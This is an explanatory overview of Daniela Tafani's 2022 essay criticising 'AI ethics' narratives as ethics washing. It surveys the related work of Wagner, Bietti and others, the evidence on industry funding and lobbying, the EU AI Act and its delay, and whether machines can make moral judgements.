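# Daniela Tafani's essay "What's wrong with 'AI ethics' narratives"

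## What is the essay, and which earlier criticism does it continue?

Daniela Tafani's *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives* (2022) is an essay in political philosophy about how large technology companies present the moral problems of artificial intelligence (AI). In the second half of the 2010s, companies, governments and professional associations issued many statements of ethical principles for AI, and companies paid for much of the academic research on the subject. Tafani, a philosopher at the University of Pisa, argues that this activity rests on a false picture of AI and of ethics, which suits the companies because it keeps binding law away. She calls this picture "AI ethics" narratives, using inverted commas because she thinks a genuine ethics of AI would look quite different.

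Tafani's 2022 essay continues an earlier criticism based on the suspicion that firms use ethics to escape regulation. Ben Wagner, a researcher on technology policy, set out this suspicion in a short book chapter in 2018, which Tafani cites. Her own contribution is mostly philosophical. She explains why people believe the "AI ethics" narratives and what mistakes about machines and morality the narratives rest on.

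Most of the systems Tafani has in mind are built with machine learning (ML), in which programmers fit a statistical model to a large body of data instead of writing out every rule. A bank may use such a model to sort loan applicants, and an employer may use one to sort job candidates. Algorithmic fairness is the field in which researchers define fairness in measurable terms and adjust automated decisions to meet that definition. Value alignment is the wider aim of making an AI system act according to human values or intentions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can, and Tafani holds that a machine would need AGI to make moral judgements at all.

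### From Kant to machines

Tafani worked on Kant before she turned to AI. She studied in Florence and at the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa, and holds a fixed-term research post in political philosophy, according to the University of Pisa's profile page, *Daniela Tafani*. The Nexa Center in Turin, where she is a fellow, lists her books, which include a study of virtue and happiness in Kant (2006) and a history of the relation between ethics and law in the twentieth century (2014). Both interests recur in her writing on AI.

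Tafani (2020), in *Sulla moralità artificiale* ("On artificial morality"), criticised the idea that self-driving cars face moral dilemmas about whom to kill in an unavoidable crash. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had collected almost 40 million answers to such dilemmas through an online game, in which players chose, for instance, between people of higher and lower social status. They proposed that the aggregated preferences could guide the programming of cars where law and settled moral principles gave no answer. Tafani replied that the law has no gap here, because where a constitution protects the right to life and forbids discrimination, nobody may ask whose life is worth more. She concluded that autonomous machines tempt people to replace law with ethics, moral judgement with a computed summary of popular preferences, and human action with the opaque working of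 a machine.

In the same paper, Tafani criticized Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who had proposed counting some artificial systems as moral agents even though they have no consciousness or intentions. Under their definition, even a hospital thermostat could qualify if it monitored patients' well-being and adjusted the temperature accordingly. Tafani objected that the definition leaves out most of what makes an agent moral. She also objected that if the machine is an agent, the search for a responsible human can stop there, which she remarked manufacturers could only welcome.

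A year later, in *L'imperativo categorico come algoritmo* ("The categorical imperative as an algorithm"), Tafani (2021) asked whether Kant could supply a moral rule for computers. She argued that no algorithm can carry out his universalisation test, the test of whether everyone could adopt the rule behind an action without contradiction. Kant seems a good candidate because he held that moral judgement is a matter of reason and that real moral dilemmas do not exist, and because his test appeals to the principle of non-contradiction, which sounds like something a program could check. Even without such an algorithm, Tafani thought machine ethics should start from Kant, because many constitutions contain his idea of the human being as an end in itself, and this limits what programmers may build.

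These papers are milder than the essay that followed. In 2020 Tafani wanted designers to find technical ways to stop machines from reproducing human prejudice, and in 2021 she said research on machine ethics could help govern systems that act alongside people. By 2022 she was calling such technical fixes a diversion and saying that money spent on AI ethics research paid for "smokescreens and mirrors".

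### The essay and its argument

*What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives* (2022) appeared in the *Bollettino telematico di filosofia politica*, an online journal of political philosophy. Tafani sits on the journal's editorial board. The essay is 22 pages long and has 139 references. The journal offered it for open peer review, with space for readers' comments under each part. Tafani also placed a copy in Zenodo, a public research repository, where the record is dated 7 October 2022.

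Tafani argues that "AI ethics" narratives combine a deliberately deceptive story about what machine learning systems are and can do with a misconception of what ethics is. People who accept both treat the harm done by automated decisions as a set of separate biases that engineers can remove, or as a problem of giving machines the right values. They stop asking whether machines should make such decisions at all. This serves the companies, in her view, because structural injustices that would be expensive for them to correct are ignored, and industry self-regulation replaces law.

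After a short introduction, Tafani identifies three habits of magical thinking in popular accounts of AI. People treat a machine as though it had a mind; they overlook the labour, energy and minerals behind the result; and they believe that a system can predict what a particular person will do, which she compares to astrology. Her main example of the first habit is ELIZA, the conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. One version imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

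The third part turns from credulity to those who profit from it, and to what Tafani calls cultural capture, in which an industry shapes research and common sense until regulators share its view. She then discusses fairness, value alignment and the argument about AGI. In the fifth part she takes up the trolley problem and a prototype program for moral judgement, and borrows Richard Feynman's phrase "cargo cult science" for attempts to copy the outward form of moral judgement without what makes it work. In the last part, which is political, she writes that genuine AI ethics means paying people for their work, taking environmental impact into account, collecting less personal data, and refusing to use opaque statistics to make decisions about people's lives.

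Ethics washing, the display of ethical commitments without any change in conduct, to protect a reputation or avoid binding rules, is therefore one strand among several. Tafani says that others have examined the corporate aims of the narratives sociologically and that philosophical analyses are rarer, so she treats the practice briefly. She says almost nothing about corporate ethics boards, a favourite target of other critics. She criticises companies for approving hundreds of similar declarations and guidelines, all of them abstract and empty, and for behaving as if respect for rights depended on each person's good heart. To explain how this works, she relies on other people's research, and Wagner's explanation is the most direct.

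### Ben Wagner's chapter

Wagner (2018) wrote the five-page *Ethics as an escape from regulation* for a volume marking ten years of the book *Profiling the European Citizen*. He was then an assistant professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, and he calls the text a "provocation" in the abstract to his own version. Wagner argues that nearly all policy makers agree something must be done about new technologies, but few can say what. Ethics then looks like a concrete but soft policy for governments that cannot or will not regulate. He sums this up by writing that "'ethics' is the new 'industry self-regulation.'" He adds at once that this is unfair to the many people who think hard about ethical frameworks for technology, and that he objects to the political use of their subject.

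His example from industry is Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory. At a conference, a member of its ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had by then received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, for which the speaker blamed the British government. (*Ethics Washing Is When Ethics is A Substitute for Regulation*, on the website DataEthics, quotes a version of the passage that places the remarks at the Conference on World Affairs in 2018.) The example shows that a company can claim to be ethical despite a breach of law. But one remark by an unnamed speaker, made after the event, cannot show that DeepMind's ethics team delayed or weakened any rule.

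Wagner spends more space on the European Commission, where he has a text to work from. In 2018 the Commission announced that it would draw up ethics guidelines for AI based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asks why it did not simply call for those rights to be put into effect. People can go to court over a fundamental right but not over an ethical guideline that restates it, so he calls the rights in the guidelines "potential fundamental rights". The Commission threatened stricter regulation without saying when it would come or what it would contain. Wagner thinks companies would probably have to violate the guidelines often and publicly before the Commission acted, which gives anyone who wants binding law a perverse reason to hope for violations.

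The guidelines were also to build on principles from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, the Commission's main advisory body on ethics. Those principles include human dignity but omit freedom of assembly and cultural rights, and they add sustainability, which has little to do with the Charter. Any such list involves selection, which creates the risk of "ethics shopping". Wagner takes this phrase, without defining it, from the European Group itself, which had warned of the danger and attributed it to a patchwork of regulation. The phrase now usually means that an organisation chooses, from the many available sets of principles, the ones that suit what it already does. It then uses them to justify its conduct after the fact, without changing it.

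Wagner credits the term "ethics washing" to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner later acknowledged that a consultancy called Castlebridge had already used it in the title of a 2016 analysis of Facebook's ethics report.

The chapter ends constructively. Wagner separates "thin" approaches to ethics or human rights in technology from "thick" ones, and an approach counts as thick only if it meets at least these conditions:

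1. The organisation involves everyone with a relevant stake, early and regularly.
2. Somebody external and independent, though not necessarily a public body, oversees it.
3. It is open about how and why it took its decisions.
4. It keeps a stable list of standards and can justify choosing some values and rights over others.
5. It does not let ethics substitute for fundamental or human rights.
6. It states how its commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

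A company that must justify its choice of values cannot easily pick whichever ones suit it, and a company that must say what happens when its principles conflict with the law will find it harder to offer those principles as a substitute for law. Wagner thought that DeepMind and the Commission both failed on many of these points, though he was judging only a plan in the Commission's case, since its expert group did not publish a draft until 18 December 2018. His list also lacks a penalty for companies that sign up to it and then ignore it.

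### What Tafani takes, and what she leaves

Tafani cites Wagner's chapter twice for the term, which she writes as "ethic washing", and once, with other works, for the claim that firms substitute self-regulation for law. She does not use the DeepMind case or the six conditions. "Ethics shopping" appears only in her bibliography, as part of Wagner's title. The omission fits her argument, since shopping implies a choice between different declarations and she considers them all alike.

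Tafani and Wagner disagree about what ethics is still good for. In the chapter, Wagner says that law and ethics exist side by side, and that they can and should meet when engineers design a product. He developed this view with the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix in *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* (Delacroix and Wagner, 2021). They accept the whole criticism of corporate ethics, writing that the real purpose of the boards and guidelines is political, and that a board has done its job if it prevents or narrows legal regulation. By then they also had the EU guidelines, and found that the draft had reduced fundamental rights to formulas such as "do good" and "do no harm". But they reject the conclusion that ethics and regulation are rivals. They see ethics as the open question of how one should live, and think it should serve the law as a critical friend.

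Delacroix and Wagner take British medicine as their model. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of fellow doctors accepts the practice the doctor followed. Critics complain that this lets medical ethics take over from medical law. Delacroix and Wagner answer that a profession can earn this latitude by working out its standards collectively and with lay people. They point to the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors. Until 1995 its guidance dealt mainly with misconduct for which doctors could lose their registration, and afterwards it set out what good practice requires. They want professional bodies in computing to develop in a similar way, with real sanctions, which the 2018 list lacked. They say expressly that this depends on robust regulation from above.

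Tafani does not cite Wagner's paper, though she agrees with much of it. Like Wagner, she regards the trolley problem as a distraction from the failings of actual cars and thinks that the abuse of ethics breeds distrust of ethics itself. She ends by demanding that the law protect individual rights instead of leaving them to the self-certification of those who profit from violating them, which is close to Wagner's fifth condition. Her remedy goes further, because she wants no ML system to make decisions with legal, financial or social consequences for someone's life, however good the ethical framework around it.

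The essay also gives professional ethics no part in the solution. Tafani objects to the belief that public morality is a technical matter for the few, and her objection would apply to a code that engineers write for engineers. Delacroix and Wagner partly meet this objection by insisting on lay participation. The sanctions they hoped for were still largely missing in 2021. The code of the Association for Computing Machinery, one of the main professional bodies in the field, called violations inconsistent with membership, but Delacroix and Wagner could not tell from its rules whether a member who broke the code would have to leave.

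## How are ethics codes supposed to keep binding law away, and have they?

Tafani explains how talk of ethics can take the place of law. Large technology companies pay for research on the harm that their own systems do. By choosing what to fund, they influence which questions researchers ask, how they frame them, and even how critical the results sound. Researchers then treat each harm as a bias for engineers to remove. Meanwhile, companies issue one set of abstract principles after another, hoping for a kind of trust that, she remarks, nobody would grant the butcher or the baker. The political question of whether an employer or a court should use such a system at all comes to look like a technical one about metrics and assessment tools, and so a matter for experts. People no longer discuss the option of not building the system or of refusing to use it.

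Tafani sees a plain financial motive. Companies could build models with explicit criteria that people can inspect, at least for health, education, employment, justice and finance, but these would take much longer and cost much more. She says companies also use rougher methods, such as punishing dissent, disparaging research that threatens them and co-opting their weaker critics.

Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control, often because the industry offers incentives such as a well-paid job later on. Cultural capture works by persuasion. Officials who read industry-funded studies, consult industry-funded experts and hear that the critics are Luddites may come to see the problem as the industry sees it, without receiving anything. Tafani thinks companies use persuasion instead of incentives or alongside them. This makes her claim hard to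 prove, because payments can be traced, while an official who has absorbed the industry's view looks much like one who has considered the matter and agrees. Proving it fully would require showing that companies paid for research, that the money changed the research, and that the research changed what lawmakers did.

### The evidence on funding and influence

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which had funded research through its own council since the 1950s. The people who ran the council's funding, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking, and most of the money went to research unrelated to those dangers. To see how far technology money reaches, the Abdallas checked the websites and CVs of computer science professors at four leading North American universities (MIT, Stanford,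 Berkeley and Toronto). They could establish the funding of 33 professors who had published on AI ethics since 2015. Of these, 19 (58%) had at some point received money directly from one of 14 large technology companies. When they also counted funding during graduate study and past employment, including internships, the number rose to 32.

However, the share with direct funding was also 58% among professors who worked on AI of any kind (48 of 83), so the companies may simply have been funding AI research in general. Another 16 ethics researchers published too little about their funding for the Abdallas to classify them. The Abdallas warn that four elite universities cannot represent all of academia. They also do not claim that the companies meant to sway anyone, since historians know the tobacco industry's intentions only from documents that came out in litigation. Tafani cites their paper,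 with two magazine investigations, for the statement that large technology companies promote and fund AI ethics "almost entirely", which is a stronger claim than the Abdallas' figures support.

There is better evidence of influence on what researchers write, but it comes from inside a company. In December 2020 the Reuters reporters Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin described a new review at Google for papers on "sensitive topics" (Insurance Journal, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’*, 2020). Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up subjects such as face analysis or bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One manager told researchers writing about recommendation systems, such as the one that picks videos on YouTube, to "take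 great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges. Their draft had raised concerns about disinformation, discrimination and political polarization. In the published version they wrote that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content.

Another paper in the same Reuters story bears more directly on law. Google researchers had found that a language system could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, and their draft described how this might infringe copyright or break European privacy law. After the company's review, they removed the discussion of legal risks. Anyone drafting legislation would have learned less from the published paper than from the draft, though Reuters did not report that any lawmaker relied on the paper. The researchers under pressure were also Google employees,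 whose position differs from that of a professor with a grant.

Rodrigo Ochigame's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (The Intercept, 2019) comes closest to showing how a law is made. Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate student researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. In 2018 the Partnership on AI, a group founded by Microsoft, Google/DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Amazon, asked its academic members to contribute to a joint statement on S.B. 10, a California bill that would abolish cash bail and expand the use of software to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Ochigame and several colleagues opposed such software altogether because it learns from records of arrests and convictions, which partly reflect how the police have treated different groups. The Partnership's draft treated this as a problem of data quality and validation. Joichi Ito, the lab's director,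 complained privately that the Partnership's people "water down stuff we try to say". After criticism, the Partnership's staff added that many experts thought no one should be jailed on a score alone, without an individual hearing.

In this case, at least, a political objection became a list of technical requirements. But Ochigame does not show that the statement changed the bill, and notes that none of the Partnership's major firms sold this kind of software, so they had little revenue to lose by making the concession. Facial recognition was a much larger market for them. Microsoft lobbied, notably in Washington state, for laws that would require technical adjustments such as tests for bias. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville banned the technology outright, so the talk of ethical AI had not stopped people there from seeing refusal as an option.

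Ochigame also states the thesis more carefully than Tafani does. In this version, companies can live with no law, or with a moderate law that requires technical adjustments, but resist a law that restricts or bans a product. Large firms may even prefer the moderate law, because they can afford the staff to comply with it. On this view, ethics talk mainly affects which law a country gets. One of Ochigame's own examples fits neither version well, because in it the prospect of trouble with regulators seems to have helped produce ethics research. Cynthia Dwork, a founder of research on algorithmic fairness, recalled that her managers at Microsoft encouraged the work because they wanted an advertising service "free of regulatory problems".

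Tafani relies on Thilo Hagendorff's review of the codes. In the 2019 preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff compared 21 major guidelines and found that privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of them. He observed that the most frequent themes were those for which engineers had technical fixes or could develop them. Only one document dealt with hidden costs such as poorly paid data labelling and energy use, and none raised the industry's funding of research. The published version covers 22 guidelines and has similar results. According to the summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, privacy and fairness each appeared in 82% of them and accountability in 77%. These findings support Tafani's complaint that the guidelines resemble one another and favour what engineers can measure.

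Hagendorff also reports an experiment in which other researchers tested whether a code changes what people decide. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical decisions set at work, and showed only some of them the code of the Association for Computing Machinery. Those who saw the code did not answer significantly differently from those who didn't. Reading a code once is a weak test of what a profession could do with one, but the result gives little reason to think that publishing principles alone changes conduct. Hagendorff also argues that companies' guidelines discourage binding law, but he has no test of that claim. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had given a similar warning, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019).

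The Abdallas document funding, Reuters and Ochigame document influence, and Hagendorff documents the codes' contents. None of them identifies a law that ethics codes or ethics research prevented or weakened.

A more recent study, *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026), comes from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. It reports that the digital industry's yearly spending on lobbying in the EU rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. It also works from the text of the law, comparing the European Commission's November 2025 proposals for loosening EU digital law, known as the Digital Omnibus, with papers that companies and trade associations had sent to governments. Some of the matches are close. DigitalEurope, an association whose members include the largest technology companies, asked the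 Commission to clarify that data under a code name is not personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify the person, and the Commission proposed a rule to that effect. A match does not prove that the lobbying caused the proposal, especially where governments asked for the same thing, but this evidence comes much closer to showing that lobbying weakened a law than anything Tafani had in 2022.

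The arguments in these papers were mostly about innovation and legal certainty. The one exception came from Dot Europe, another association, which wrote to the Danish government that AI developers need access to sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity and health, to ensure "accuracy, fairness, and cultural relevance". Dot Europe was using fairness as a reason to relax a legal protection, much as Tafani would expect.

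The study supports Tafani's case less on the point that matters most to her. The Commission proposed to let companies make fully automated decisions with legal effects, for instance on credit, more freely than existing data protection rules allow. The two groups concluded that this proposal resulted mainly from lobbying by insurers, although technology companies would benefit too. A theory about technology companies and their ethics programmes leaves out insurers.

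### The AI Act as a test

The EU's experience is evidence against the claim that ethics codes keep law away. The Commission published its ethics guidelines in 2019 and proposed the AI Act two years later, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Refusing to use a system also remained an option, since Article 5 of the Act bans some of the practices that Tafani attacks. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may use it to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits.

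The bans are narrow, however. The Act permits AI for most of the decisions that worry Tafani, such as hiring and lending, and imposes duties on those who build or use it. This is close to the moderate law that, in Ochigame's account, large companies can accept, and far from Tafani's demand that no such system make decisions about people's lives. One could therefore count the Act as a success for cultural capture, but the thesis becomes very hard to refute if it is confirmed whether or not a law passes. The fairer conclusion is that the strong version, in which self-regulation replaces law, failed in Europe, while the weaker version, in which ethics talk makes a moderate law more likely than a ban, remains possible but unproven. Nobody can say whether the EU would have legislated sooner if it had not begun with guidelines.

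An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2028. The legislators also made the Act stricter in one respect, adding bans on systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

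Businesses had complained about the Act from early on. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens and Meta's chief AI scientist, asked the EU to pull back its draft, warning of a "critical productivity gap" between Europe and America (Fortune, 2023). Two years later the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a "two-year clock-stop" (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). Airbus, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz also signed, and the signatories cited global competition (The Star, 2025, *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*). Most of these are industrial firms that want to use AI, not the American companies whose ethics programmes Tafani had in mind.

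Slaughter and May's *EU announces major digital and data simplification package* linked the delay to intense lobbying by businesses and technology companies and to perceived pressure from the Trump administration. Vice President JD Vance had attacked EU regulation as "excessive" in February 2025.

The Commission attributed the delay to the late arrival of the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025). Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027 after Big Tech* (2025) quotes an official who insisted that "simplification is not deregulation". While legislators were still debating the delay, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked them in *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026) to grant it quickly and then reopen the structure of the Act, again for the sake of competitiveness.

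In these reports, the companies never argue that their ethical principles make the law unnecessary. The appeals to rights came from opponents of delay. Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* reports that consumer and digital rights groups, with more than 40 other associations, warned against "rolling back fundamental rights" and saw no credible evidence that simplification was necessary. Tafani could reply that the fear of falling behind is itself cultural capture, since officials who feel it have accepted the industry's belief that whatever is technically possible and profitable must happen. That may be right, but it would mean that cultural capture can work without ethics codes, and we can learn little about what the codes do from the best-documented weakening of AI law in Europe.

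### Whether voluntary commitments bind

Tafani also holds that companies can drop a promise whenever it becomes expensive, which matters even if codes do not block legislation. *How Can We Know if You are Serious* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) offers a way to check whether an organisation is committed to ethics. It defines ethics washing as signalling such a commitment without acting in line with it, whatever the organisation's intentions. It also holds that an ethics office has power only if other departments depend on it, nobody can easily replace it, and its removal would seriously disrupt the organisation. Google's external advisory council of 2019 fails this test badly. Its unpaid members were to meet four times a year and give advice that the company could ignore, and Google dissolved it after nine days.

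In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, dropped its commitments to pause whether or not its competitors did. Critics held this against it in a public statement before its stock market listing (The Next Web, "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO", November 2026). A company that openly withdraws a promise is no longer signalling it, so the withdrawal need not count as ethics washing on the behavioural definition. But it does fit Tafani's point, because the promise lasted only as long as the company wanted it to.

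In the other case, Anthropic kept its limits. It sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restriction, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, although a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026). A company can therefore keep a voluntary limit even under a heavy penalty, but no outsider could have compelled Anthropic to do so. The case also complicates Tafani's reliance on the state to restrain companies, since here the state punished a company for restraining itself.

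### Ethics bashing and political ethics

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti uses the term "ethics bashing" for the conclusion that, because codes bind so unreliably, ethics is useless and only law and political organising matter. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) accepts that companies have used the word "ethics" to support self-regulation. But she objects that their critics make the same mistake as the companies when they treat ethics as if it were the advisory boards and self-governance schemes that carry its name. Some critics also set philosophy against political action or dismiss it as ivory-tower talk. For Bietti, moral philosophy is a way of inquiring into any practice and comparing policies, and anyone who wants to explain why self-regulation is wrong will need it.

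Gijs van Maanen, a researcher at Utrecht University, puts more of the blame on ethics itself. In *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, van Maanen (2022) argues that academic ethicists made their subject easy to abuse by concentrating on principles and dilemmas. He recalls that when Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin worked on an American commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s, its members usually agreed about what to do in a particular case but began to disagree when they discussed the principles behind it. Following the political philosopher Raymond Geuss, van Maanen would begin by asking who does what to whom and for whose benefit, when to act, and what makes the present arrangement seem legitimate. He adds his own question about whom to act with. He admits that funding and lobbying may also be to blame, but does not study them at length.

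Tafani cites Bietti on how the abuse of ethics breeds distrust of it, and she counts the discrediting of moral philosophy among the harms. Her reply to both critics is that genuine AI ethics is political, because questions about pay, surveillance and monopoly are moral questions, and answering them takes law and probably social conflict. Mühlhoff argues similarly in his *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (2025). He calls the search for biases a free service to the industry, and says it is the companies that need to be aligned with human values, through regulation.

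This clears Tafani of the charge that she despises moral philosophy, but only partly of ethics bashing. She writes that AI ethics, in the form of algorithmic fairness or value alignment, can for the moment be left to novelists and filmmakers, which dismisses a whole field of research along with its sponsors. Van Maanen would not be wholly satisfied either, because Tafani bases her case against automated decisions on Kant's rule that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. She applies it to hiring, credit and criminal justice alike, without the close study of each practice that he asks for. She can answer that a right that depends on the details of each case protects nobody very well, which is also why she wants the protection in law.

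## Why does the essay say that machines cannot be made fair or moral, and does that hold?

Tafani dismisses fairness and alignment as subjects for novelists, which depends on her claim that machines are incapable of moral judgement. To support that claim, she first explains why people overestimate AI, then lists what a machine would need to make moral judgements.

### Magical thinking

Tafani says that treating a machine as though it had a mind is magic in Freud's sense, because it puts psychological laws in place of natural ones. Programmers do this too. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues misled themselves by naming parts of their programs UNDERSTAND or GOAL, after the faculties they hoped to reproduce.

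Joseph Weizenbaum had seen the same thing among users of ELIZA, his imitation psychotherapist. He was shocked that his secretary wanted privacy with the program, that practising psychiatrists saw it as a first step towards automatic psychotherapy, and that people were horrified to learn he meant to read their conversations with it. He concluded that even educated people greatly exaggerate the powers of a technology they do not understand, and that the public will base its decisions about the technology on these exaggerated beliefs.

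Tafani thinks people now make this mistake with language models. A person who answers a question sensibly has normally understood it, so users assume the model has too. In her view, the model handles the forms of words without access to their meaning, and understands no more than an old typewriter did. She also doesn't accept that understanding will come with the next version. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called that expectation the fallacy of the first step, and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

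The second habit is to admire the result and overlook what produced it, as a magician's audience does. Tafani lists the energy and water that data centres use, the lake of toxic waste at Baotou in Inner Mongolia, and the badly paid piecework of preparing the data. Amazon named its marketplace for such piecework Mechanical Turk, after the eighteenth-century chess machine that hid a human player. This complaint would be just as serious if the machines worked perfectly.

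By contrast, the belief that a system can foresee what a particular person will do is either true or false. Tafani says the word "prediction" misleads people. A model can predict the next word in a text, but that doesn't mean it can predict whether a defendant will commit a crime. Those who think so treat every correlation as meaningful, as astrologers do, and assume that the future will repeat the past.

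### The argument from general intelligence

Set out as premises, Tafani's case against moral machines looks like this:

1. A machine that makes moral judgements needs an ethical theory that leaves no genuine dilemmas and that enough people share for its use to be publicly acceptable.
2. Somebody must be able to translate the theory, or a coherent part of it, into computation.
3. The machine must reason logically, understand language, tell causes from correlations and have common sense. It must also be able to act on its own idea of a law, and not merely in conformity with one.
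4. Only AGI would have these abilities, and nobody has a realistic idea of how to build it.
5. Algorithmic fairness and value alignment depend on the same conditions.

Tafani leaves consciousness, freedom and empathy aside and argues only about moral reasoning. She concludes that without AGI, research on fairness and alignment can only be cargo cult ethics. In Richard Feynman's story, Pacific islanders had seen military aircraft bring goods during the war. Afterwards they copied the form of an airfield perfectly, with runways and a man in a hut wearing wooden headphones, but no aircraft landed.

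The first two conditions seem too demanding. Most people could not state an ethical theory, let alone one without dilemmas, and they still know genocide is wrong. Tafani could reply that a machine in public use, unlike an individual, needs a public justification. But that is a condition for using the machine legitimately, and the machine might be able to make moral judgments without one.

Tafani's evidence that machines lack the necessary abilities was Delphi, a research prototype trained on a large catalogue of people's moral judgements. It produced the judgements that someone should commit genocide if it made him happy, and that eating children was "okay" if he was really hungry. She wrote that no AI system of the day could reject even options that everyone finds repugnant, and that no machine learning system could ever make a moral judgement.

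The claim about the systems of the day no longer holds for those of 2026. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) tested ten leading language models on 229 acts that people had checked beforehand. It used the Elo scale, which ranks chess players, to score the models' judgements of single acts and of people described by two acts. The scores for single acts accounted for 73% of the variation in the scores for pairs. All ten models gave extra weight to the more extreme act in a pair, and they tended to depart from the predicted score on the same pairs. Delphi had failed at a similar, though not identical, task, since adding a harmless clause about happiness or hunger was enough to stop it condemning an atrocity. The newer models combine moral information in an orderly way that Delphi did not.

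It is harder to say whether any of this amounts to moral judgement. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) distinguishes moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is the capacity to produce them for appropriate reasons. It takes the distinction from Haas and colleagues, who warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable underlying commitments. Tafani makes nearly the same point, but Haas and colleagues treat the problem as a difficulty for evaluation, which better tests might overcome.

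*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to Tafani's conclusion. It notes that human moral judgement also draws on feeling, bodily experience and taking part in a shared moral life, and that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. If moral competence requires responsibility and concern for others, present models do not have it. Tafani is still right on that definition, but it also means that no answer from a model could be evidence against her claim.

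The comparison with the cargo cult has weakened too. The islanders failed because no aircraft came, but a model that regularly condemns atrocities does some of what its developers wanted. It is still unclear whether it will keep doing so in cases unlike those they trained it on.

### The trolley problem and the crash tests

Some people apply the trolley problem to self-driving cars and ask whom a car should hit in an unavoidable crash. Tafani compares them to the owner of a broken dishwasher that keeps flooding the house, who responds by developing an ethics of dishwashers so that the machine can decide fairly whose room to flood. She thinks manufacturers encourage the debate because it distracts people from the fact that the cars do not work. She says they cannot work because driving on ordinary city streets requires artificial general intelligence.

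She also argues, as she had in 2020, that the law already forbids the question of whose life to sacrifice. She relies on a German ruling of February 2006 that struck down a provision letting the armed forces shoot down a hijacked aircraft. In *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), the Federal Constitutional Court explains that a state that kills innocent passengers to save others treats them as mere objects, even if they are going to die anyway.

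The ruling supports her view that nobody may rank human lives, but it does not fit traffic very well. The court was considering a deliberate killing by the state, which it regarded as the means of rescue. A car that swerves to avoid one person does not need to hit another to save the first. Germany's own ethics committee on automated driving was also willing to say what a car should do when it cannot avoid hitting a person. The World Economic Forum's *Germany has developed a set of ethical guidelines for self-driving cars* (2017) reports the committee's view that the car must do the least harm and may not discriminate by age, gender, race or disability. Tafani would agree about discrimination, but the duty to do the least harm answers a question that she considers misplaced. Engineers face milder forms of that question whenever they decide how much room a car should leave a cyclist if leaving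 more brings it closer to oncoming traffic.

Tafani's claims about self-driving cars were wrong even in 2022. She wrote that they crashed into every oncoming vehicle that entered their lane and hit a third of the cyclists who crossed it. *Consumer Skepticism Toward Autonomous Driving Features Justified* (2022), a report by the American motoring organisation AAA, is the source of these figures. It recorded collisions in all 15 runs with an oncoming dummy car and in 5 of 15 runs with a dummy cyclist crossing. But AAA had tested driver assistance in a Subaru, a Hyundai and a Tesla, none of which was self-driving. These systems need a driver who stays alert throughout. Tafani also leaves out the other 30 runs, in which the cars avoided hitting a slow car or a cyclist ahead in the same lane. Confusion about self-driving cars was common at the time. In AAA's survey of American adults, 12% believed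 they could buy one and 53% were unsure.

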